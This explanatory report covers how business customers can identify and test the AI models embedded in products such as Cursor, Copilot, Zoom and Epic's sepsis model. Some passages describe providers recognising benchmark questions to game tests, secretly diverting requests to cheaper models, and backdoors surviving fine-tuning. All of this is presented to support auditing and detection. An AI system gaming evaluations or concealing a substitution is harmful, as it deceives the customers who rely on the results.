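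HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-relations software, is typical of the business products. Its Breeze agents use only OpenAI's models, which HubSpot's software selects automatically. HubSpot has compliance credentials including SOC 2, and it names the firm that did its penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. It does not publish the test method or results, so customers cannot tell whether the testers got in.

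An empty entry in the index does not prove that a company ran no tests, since a vendor may show results privately to large customers. The researchers also excluded documents about the underlying models, so they did not count Anthropic's tests of Claude in Salesforce's entry. That seems the right choice for an index of finished products. The AI companies' documents are much fuller, but they concentrate on misuse, catastrophic risks and how far a model can act on its own. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent does cover invented facts and fairness, which are closer to what an ordinary business needs to know about.

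### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor is a programming tool in which AI models write and edit code. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the product. On 19 March, before the sale, Cursor launched its own model, Composer 2. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), described the model as "frontier-level", listed prices and scores on three coding tests, and credited the improvement to Cursor's "first continued pretraining run". Pretraining is the first main stage of training, and continuing it requires an existing model. A specialist could therefore have guessed that Composer 2 had a base model, but Cursor did not name one.

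A developer who posts online as Fynn identified it within hours. As VentureBeat reports, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that can record what an application sends over the internet, and found the model's identifier in a request: "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company behind Cursor. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Cursor's previous model had blocked this sort of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery instead.)

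Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, defended the company by saying that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model. In a statement on 20 March, reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud to have provided the foundation and that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

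Moonshot's statement answered the suspicion that Cursor had taken the model without permission, but left open whether Cursor had met every condition of the licence. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user on Cursor's forum quoted a clause requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor, then valued at about $29 billion, may well have passed the revenue threshold, but its arrangement through Fireworks may have had different terms.

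Robinson's defence is reasonable as a claim to credit. Cursor added about three times as much computing as the base model took, and the result was more than a renamed Kimi K2.5. But the share of computing is a poor guide to what the finished model inherited. Hong and colleagues cite research in which backdoors hidden in open-weight models survived fine-tuning. Nothing in this episode suggests that Kimi K2.5 had a backdoor, but a customer's security team could not check for one until it knew the base model's name.

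A bank with a rule against Chinese suppliers would also have wanted to know about Moonshot's role, although Moonshot's statement implies that customers' code went to Fireworks and not to Moonshot. If Moonshot never handled the data, the bank would not have learned of its role from a subprocessor list, which would have included Fireworks but not Moonshot.

Cursor has since disclosed much more. Later in March, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explained that the company had compared candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they would run. The launch post still did not mention Kimi on 6 April, though it referred readers to the technical report. Cursor named the base model for the next version, Composer 2.5, in the announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, and put its own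 share of the computing at 85%. It has not disclosed the additional training data, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Customers of most business software could not repeat Fynn's discovery. Cursor's identifier passed through the user's own computer, where a proxy could record it. But when a meeting tool writes a summary, the vendor's server sends the request directly to the model, so it never passes through the customer's network.

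### Do Copilot's logs name the model?

To investigate a bad summary, a customer needs a record of which model wrote it. This matters for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can use different companies' models for the same feature. In its guide to Copilot's audit log, Microsoft gives sample contents for most of the main fields but leaves the samples for the model's name, version and provider blank.

Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes two full records from December 2023. The model field is empty in the first, which is from Copilot in Word. In the second, from a chat in Bing, the field contains only "DEEP_LEO", a code name with no version or provider.

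In November 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros, a site for administrators, put questions to Copilot's Researcher agent using OpenAI's model and then Claude (*Auditing Claude Usage with the Copilot Researcher Agent*, 2025). The log recorded the agent's name but not the model's. Claude seemed to generate more messages per task, so the site's script marked some records with more than three messages as "likely use of Claude", a rule the site acknowledged was largely intuition.

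Microsoft may have improved the log since then. KQL Search's *Copilot Models Used*, a query that administrators can copy, draws a pie chart from the model-name field, which suggests that the field is at least sometimes filled in. The query reads only the first model in each record, so if one model drafted a report and another revised it, the chart would miss the second. Administrators can check what their own organisation's log records by giving Researcher the same question twice, once with each model, and comparing the entries.

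Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for long tasks, shows users which model produced each response. *The model picker is a data control, not a quality dial* quotes Microsoft's documentation as promising a badge in the conversation that identifies the model. The badge is useful to the employee reading the response, but a complete log would be more useful to someone investigating a complaint six months later.

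### Bills of materials and model ancestry

Software companies produce bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, every organisation with such a list can check whether it is affected. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both have fields for a model's name, version and supplier, the data used to develop it, its performance and its known limitations. Many of the AI fields are optional, so a valid bill may contain little beyond identifying details.

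For a meeting tool, a full bill of materials would list the speech-recognition model, every language model the router can choose and any model that filters the results. The customer would then know which models could have written a summary, but not which one did, and would still lack the vendor's instructions to the models. The vendor would have to issue a new bill of materials whenever it changed a model. It is unclear how many vendors give customers such lists for their embedded models. Zoom and GitHub publish some of the same information on ordinary web pages, which customers have to keep rereading to catch changes.

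Hong and colleagues point out that an AI bill of materials covers only direct dependencies. They propose a model map instead, a diagram that traces a model's ancestry further back. Each point on the map is a model, dataset, test, website or AI service, and each link shows how one influenced another. Points can include details such as the owner, the date and whether the weights are open, while links can include the type of influence, the evidence for it and the developer's reason for relying on it. The researchers define 13 types of influence, including training on a dataset, adapting another model's weights and using a model to filter training data. A map of Composer 2 would include a link showing that its weights were adapted from Kimi K2.5, and Kimi's own map could be attached there.

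The researchers mapped the dependencies of 15 families of models by hand, mostly from technical publications, and recorded 2,778 distinct ones. Some were nine steps away from the finished model. The map for OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data, has 1,357 links. A map of a closed model may look much simpler only because its developer has published less, and a vendor that rents such a model cannot fill in what is missing.

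## What can a customer learn by testing the product?

The housing association that found no error rate in its vendor's documents can measure one itself if its contract allows testing. Working out which model writes the summaries is much harder, and often impossible with access only to the finished product.

### Building the test

Before anyone reads a summary, the association should list the failures that matter. These should be specific, such as reporting a decision that nobody made, assigning a task to the wrong person or omitting a repair deadline, because "inaccurate" is too vague to grade. Each failure needs a rule that two people would apply in the same way, for example that a deadline counts as missing only if someone said the date aloud. The association should count serious failures separately, because leaving out one gas safety check matters more than misspelling ten names.

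The association then needs a private set of cases from its real work. The error rate on a random sample of last year's meetings should resemble the rate in daily use. A smaller set of hard meetings, such as those with poor microphones or a decision reversed in the last five minutes, will expose weaknesses faster, but the association should count those results separately because they exaggerate the everyday error rate. Someone should listen to each recording and list its decisions and tasks before seeing the product's summary, because a fluent summary can easily seem complete even when it isn't.

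A test is harder to game if the customer keeps its test cases private. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions, send those to the model it advertises and answer everything else with a cheaper one. The provider could hardly do that with test cases it has never seen.

Next, the association runs the cases through the product as employees use it, from an ordinary account with the usual settings. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used a method worth copying, although they tested general chatbots and not business software. They asked every question five times, each time in a new chat with memory switched off, so that no case could influence the next. If employees leave memory on, the test account should have it on too.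 To stay within usage limits, they asked at most 150 questions in any three hours. At that pace, 500 cases take about ten hours.

Staff should grade the summaries without knowing whether each one came from before or after an update. A language model can grade them first, but people have to check its work. Wang and colleagues graded with a model, reviewed 1,280 of the results by hand and agreed with 98.7% of them. They mostly rechecked answers that the model had marked wrong. A customer should also recheck some answers that the model marked right, because any failures it missed will be among them.

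The association should save every output with its date and settings, and repeat the test every month or so and after every announced change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that many updates are unannounced, so testing only after announcements would miss them. The first test has to come early, because nobody can test last month's product. When Microsoft gave administrators 15 days' notice of OpenAI's new service in July, a customer with no saved results had little time to build a test from scratch.

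### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the association tests 300 randomly chosen meetings and finds no serious failures. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^300, which equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same bound.

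| Cases tested, none failing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

A test of fifty meetings is still worth doing because it is likely to expose a bad product. If the product gets one summary in ten wrong, the chance of at least one wrong summary in fifty is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. But passing such a small test is weak evidence that a product is safe enough for uses such as medical notes.

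The calculation assumes 300 different meetings. Summarising 60 meetings five times each also yields 300 outputs, but a speaker's accent that causes a transcription error once will probably cause it all five times. The calculation also assumes that graders catch every failure. If they catch only two in three, finding no failures in 300 summaries puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.5%. If three of the 300 summaries fail, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

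### Did an update make the product worse?

Detecting a change takes many more cases than most people would guess. Say that 2% of summaries have a serious failure before an update and 4% after it, and that the association draws new meetings for each test. The number of cases it needs in each test is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting apparent changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, which is called its power. The second bracket measures how much the two failure rates would vary by chance. The last bracket is the size of the change, squared, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many cases. The association would have to grade about 2,280 summaries in all, which would take 380 hours at ten minutes each.

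Using the same meetings before and after the update can give a better test. Suppose the association runs the same 500 meetings through both versions. Most pass both times and a few fail both times, and neither group shows which version is better. Of the rest, 12 pass before the update and fail after it, while 3 do the opposite. If the update made no difference, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. There are 2^15 = 32,768 possible sequences of 15 tosses, and 455 + 105 + 15 + 1 = 576 of them have at least 12 heads, so the chance of a result this lopsided is 576 ÷ 32,768 = 0.0176. Doubling it to allow for either direction gives a p-value of 0.035. This is an exact sign test, and a p-value below 0.05 is the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

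Pairing tests the same meetings before and after the update, so a rise in failures can't come from drawing harder meetings the second time. Suppose 10 of the 500 summaries failed before the update and 19 failed after it. Treating those totals as two unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.09, which would not pass the threshold.

A language model's summary of the same meeting can fail on Monday and pass on Tuesday with no update in between. Such flips go both ways, so they don't bias the sign test, though they can hide a small change. They do bias it if the association picks its cases based on earlier results, because in a set containing only meetings that the product once summarised well, chance flips can only make the second run look worse. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^12),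 so a first alarm is a reason to run the test again before calling the vendor.

### Why test the product and not the model?

A customer that knows the model's name could test it directly through the provider's API, which lets one program send requests to another. Testing this way is fast and easy to automate. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) reports that most evaluations of chatbots' health advice use the API because copying answers out of a chat window by hand is slow.

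Results from the API do not carry over reliably to the product. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions from nine standard tests to seven chat products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to the closest matching model on each company's API. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and their results varied less between runs. For ChatGPT, the gap between product and API was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 on the API. They then tried to reproduce the products' behaviour through the API by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly and changing the settings for randomness and reasoning. This sometimes changed the results but did not reliably close the gap. Part of the gap may come from slightly different models, because the companies do not disclose exactly which version their chat products run, and a customer who tests through the API does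 not know this either.

The gap between API and product answers varies by model and over time, so a customer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round it still scored 75 through the API, but its web answers were mostly zeros. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web, at 36, than through the API, at 15. Business software adds retrieved documents and the vendor's own instructions, so the gap there may well be wider. A customer about to bring its own model can still sensibly compare candidates through the API, as long as it tests the chosen model again inside the product.

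### Detecting a swapped model

Graded tests measure quality, but a customer may also want to know whether the model has changed, or whether it is the one the vendor named. Asking the model is unreliable. When Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models the instruction "You are LLaMA", asking the models to name themselves became a much less accurate way to identify them.

A better method compares two collections of outputs. Language models answer the same prompt differently each time, so one odd answer means nothing, but the overall pattern of many answers is fairly stable. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far apart two patterns are:

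MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

P and Q are the two sources, such as the product in March and in June. Here x and x′ are two outputs from March, and y and y′ are two from June. The function k, called a kernel, scores how alike two outputs are, and E means the average over all such pairs. If nothing has changed, a March output resembles a June output as closely as it resembles another March output, and the result is close to zero.

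For example, a customer-service product might label a message "urgent" or "routine", with k equal to 1 if two labels match and 0 if they don't. In March, three runs on the same message give urgent, urgent, routine. In June, all three runs give routine. One of the three March pairs matches, all the June pairs match, and three of the nine March-June pairs match, so MMD² is 1/3 + 1 − 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

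The customer runs a permutation test to find out whether 2/3 is large. The test pools the six labels, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way and recalculates the figure for each split. Of the 20 splits, the 8 that put both "urgent" labels in the same group give 2/3, and the other 12 give less. The p-value is 8/20, or 0.4, so this is no evidence of a change. If four March runs had all said "urgent" and four June runs had all said "routine", only 2 of the 70 possible splits would be as extreme, for a p-value of 0.029. With more outputs there are too many splits to list, so a computer tries a thousand or so at random.

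Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this method to services that rent out Meta's open-weight Llama models. They measured how similar two answers to the same prompt were by counting the positions where both had the same character or token. In the summer of 2024 they checked 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) at nine companies against the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave outputs detectably different from the original model's. All of Azure's endpoints passed. Checking one endpoint cost less than a dollar.

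A failed check does not prove that anyone cheated, because providers often quantise a model (store its weights less precisely) to cut running costs, and may also handle the randomness settings differently. In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77% chance of detecting quantised, watermarked and similarly altered models, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. It almost always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but detected a switch between two closely related Llama models only about three times in four.

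### How often do models change unannounced?

Customers can detect changes to a model without a trusted copy by monitoring its endpoint over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for up to several months. Some APIs return the log probability of each token, which measures how likely the model was to produce it, and a single token is enough to detect very small changes. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

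Most endpoints do not return log probabilities, so the same researchers and two new colleagues developed a method that needs only the text of the replies. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that make a model almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, because even a slight change to the model then makes one of them more likely. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, much as Salesforce redirects requests for retired models.

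Unofficial resellers of well-known models have a worse record. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 of their endpoints, and 11 failed an identity check. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 gave responses closer to those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. These resellers compete on price and have little reputation to lose, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how Microsoft or Zoom would act.

A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is much harder to catch than one that swaps the model completely, and it would still save money. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that sent a fifth of its requests to a quantised copy of the model. The MMD test flagged this provider barely more often than it flagged one that had made no substitution.

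*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a way to estimate the share of requests that a provider diverts to a substitute model. The tester asks for random numbers, which every model produces with its own bias. If 5% of the promised model's answers, 65% of the substitute's and 23% of the provider's look suspicious, the estimated share of diverted requests is (0.23 − 0.05) ÷ (0.65 − 0.05) = 30%. In tests on pairs of models that were different enough to tell apart, the method detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time on average. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, because the providers ran it differently.

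Honest differences of that kind are the main obstacle. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for them by using a local copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each answer is, adjusting for any shift that affects the whole batch and counting the answers that still look odd. When a tenth of 200 requests went to another model, it detected the diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test and the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected it in the main settings when recalibrated to tolerate the same honest differences. But *API-TAIL* never caught a 10% diversion in one of the settings where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. A business customer may be most likely to meet that kind of swap. The method also needs the advertised model's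 weights, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could use it to check for Claude or a closed GPT model.

### Using these tests inside a finished product

Researchers designed most of these methods for developers who rent models directly, and customers of finished software lack several things the methods need. The search for evenly balanced prompts works best with randomness set to its minimum, but a meeting tool has no setting for this. It also doesn't show log probabilities.

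The customer also has nothing trustworthy to compare the product with. A customer could collect answers from Claude through Anthropic's API, but the vendor's hidden instructions would make the product's answers different even if it ran the same model. The customer can only fairly compare the product's current answers with its earlier ones.

That comparison can produce false alarms. If the product searches company documents, its answers change whenever someone edits a file, so the test account needs a folder that nobody touches. Routing is harder to deal with, because a router like Zoom's may send most of one busy afternoon's requests to a single model. A permutation test would then report a change even though the product was working normally. The customer can spread each run over the same hours and weekdays, and first compare two ordinary weeks to see how much the results usually differ.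 Even Gao and colleagues' design, which needs relatively few answers, takes 250 per check, which could use up much of a small customer's allowance.

A positive result means only that something has changed. The change could be in the model, the instructions, a filter or the search method, and it could be an improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared Llama services on a programming test, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

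The statistical test is therefore most useful as an alarm. It needs no grading, so a customer could run 25 fixed prompts every week and have staff grade the full set only when the outputs shift. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools an agent chooses instead of the words it writes. This could suit business software well, because a customer can often see whether an agent looked up an order or issued a refund, even if a filter has rewritten its message.

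### What testing from outside misses

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and ordinary test sets do not reliably find hidden backdoors or inputs designed by an attacker. Testers cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. Good results can also mislead them. A hiring tool, for example, might pass a simple statistical check for discrimination and still reason in a biased way that shows up with other applicants.

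Testing can miss rare failures even when there is no attacker. If a product invents a disciplinary warning in one summary out of 10,000, a customer who tests it on 300 meetings has a 3% chance of catching the problem. A vendor whose product writes a million summaries a month would generate about a hundred false warnings in that time. A hundred customers who each tested 300 different meetings could together rule out a rate much above one in 10,000, if they all had the same configuration and shared their results.

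Neumann and Singh note that testing a whole application does not show how its components produced the result. A housing association that finds invented deadlines in 4% of summaries can't tell whether the transcription, the instructions or the model caused them. Casper and colleagues recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, data and the developer's own test results. A business customer could realistically get some of this. For example, a vendor could share a list of known failures without disclosing the model's weights, and the association would then know which meetings to test first.

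*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum that any informative audit needs, because it produces evidence about the actual system. It argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but they may not if the company can recognise a test or changes the model afterwards.

### Proving which model ran

The provider could also supply proof of which model answered, so customers would not have to infer this from outputs. The most practical method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the process, called attestation. At launch, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.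 The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one before it sends anything.

Speed is no longer a strong objection to this protection. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model with and without it. The protected version produced 15% fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time, but only 3% fewer with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service runs. Many companies already sell access to models protected this way, according to *πCreds* (2026).

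A fingerprint is useful only if someone can establish what it stands for. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) says attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", so outsiders also need audited source code from which they can rebuild the same fingerprint. For a closed model, the provider would have to publish a fingerprint of the weights. The vendor would also have to run its router and instructions inside the sealed environment. Otherwise, the customer would know which model ran but not what instructions the vendor gave it. *πCreds* reports that attackers with access to the hardware can extract the signing key in practice, which makes the attestation worthless. The company that runs the data centre has that access, and it may be the company the customer wants to check.

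With cryptographic proofs, customers don't have to trust the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that a model with those weights produced the answer from the customer's input. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow because it has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation, using arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system needs more than 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens.

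But the technology is improving quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a system called Attestable, whose maker reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single chip. At that rate, a 400-token summary would take under eight seconds, not counting the time to process the transcript. That would be fast enough for meeting summaries, though the models behind leading office assistants are probably much larger.

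A faster method checks only part of the calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the provider first commits to the weights and to a record of the whole calculation. The checker then picks one output at random and traces a single path back through the model, layer by layer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the provider's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with Llama-2-7B. The method is good at catching a provider that runs an entirely different model. But each check reveals the few weights along the path, which the owner of a closed model may not accept.

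None of these proofs would show that a summary is correct or where a model came from. If Cursor had supplied one for Composer 2, it would have confirmed that Composer 2 wrote the code, but not that the model was based on Kimi K2.5. Proofs would be more useful for catching unannounced changes. A vendor that routes requests among five models would have to publish a fingerprint for each and replace it whenever that model was updated. Customers could then see a change on the day it happened instead of inferring it from a month of summaries.

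## What have independent evaluations of embedded models found?

Outside researchers have tested few embedded models as thoroughly as the sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes electronic records software. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic released the model in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* described the first large test of the model, at a time when 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's records software.

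### The sepsis model at Michigan

Epic told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks people by risk. Here, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

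*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed 1,709. The other 6,128 flagged stays did not involve sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

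Doctors had already spotted many of those 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged. Hospitals call the work of dealing with so many alerts the alert burden, and when it is heavy, staff learn to ignore alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

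Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the set-up "hypothetical" and said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, and that customers have "complete transparency" into it.

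The point about the 183 patients is fair, since an alert that saves a life may be worth 37 that don't. The point about the threshold is weaker, because AUC covers every possible threshold and changing the setting would not have raised it. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the two-thirds of cases missed at a score of 6. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a committee at Michigan Medicine had chosen 6 for the hospital's real alerts, and that Epic recommended a score between 5 and 8.

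Most of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's probably comes from how each defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the university that Epic had in effect trained the model to find cases doctors had already noticed, at the time they noticed them. He thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

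Kamran and colleagues showed how much timing matters by calculating the AUC in three ways for 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 using every score up to the day the patient went home, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Earlier scores also rest on less data, which would hold back any model. Epic's range could be accurate by Epic's own definition even if a nurse could learn almost nothing from the alert.

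The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, which was below Epic's range at all nine hospitals.

### Epic's other models

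*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Sepsis was one of the areas where the models performed worse.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC from outside studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
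| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The deterioration model performed about as well as Epic said it would, unlike the sepsis model. Some of the gaps between Epic's figures and independent results for the other models are less serious than they look. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model tested it only on cancer patients, among whom high risk is common and ranking patients by risk is harder. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUC of 0.82, much closer to Epic's figure but still below it. Two of the three sepsis studies come from Michigan Medicine and cover overlapping dates, so they are not fully separate evidence.

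Epic publishes its own figures in "model briefs" that only people with a customer's login can read. The briefs give some support to the company's claim of transparency, but only for customers. Patients and outside researchers can get the figures only if someone at a customer shares them.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt sepsis model trained on a newer clinical definition called Sepsis-3. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records before they switch it on.

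Two members of the 2021 team, Andrew Wong and Singh, took part in the largest test of the new version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, which let the researchers compare them on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. This time, the results were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

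False alarms remain common. When the researchers set the alert to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the old model. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its nurses too many alerts. The results also leave out some of the sickest arriving patients, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the patients with sepsis.

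Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a retrained copy at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, before any clinician saw its scores. Over 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. Because the AUC varied this much with the definition alone, it would be wrong to credit Epic's engineers with the whole difference between 0.89 and Michigan's 0.63 from 2021. Wong and colleagues' side-by-side test is a better guide to how much the model improved.

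How well the model appears to perform also depends on what hospitals choose to count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local retraining on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse on shift experiences.

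The studies disagree about how to handle repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to silence them for a while after the first alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one. The Tufts model had not been retrained locally, so hospitals that have retrained theirs may get better results, but they would be wise to test the silencing rule as well as the model.

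Nobody has yet shown that the new version saves lives. One hospital recorded 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it introduced alerts based on Epic's model. But Dutta and colleagues note that the hospital identified cases through billing codes, and that staff who look harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

Many hospitals have not moved to the better model. Epic reported that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals between them were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Upgrading takes local work, and where nobody does that work, a model with years of poor results stays in use. Copilot customers have the opposite problem of too little control, because Microsoft can change the underlying model for all of them overnight.

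### Legal research tools

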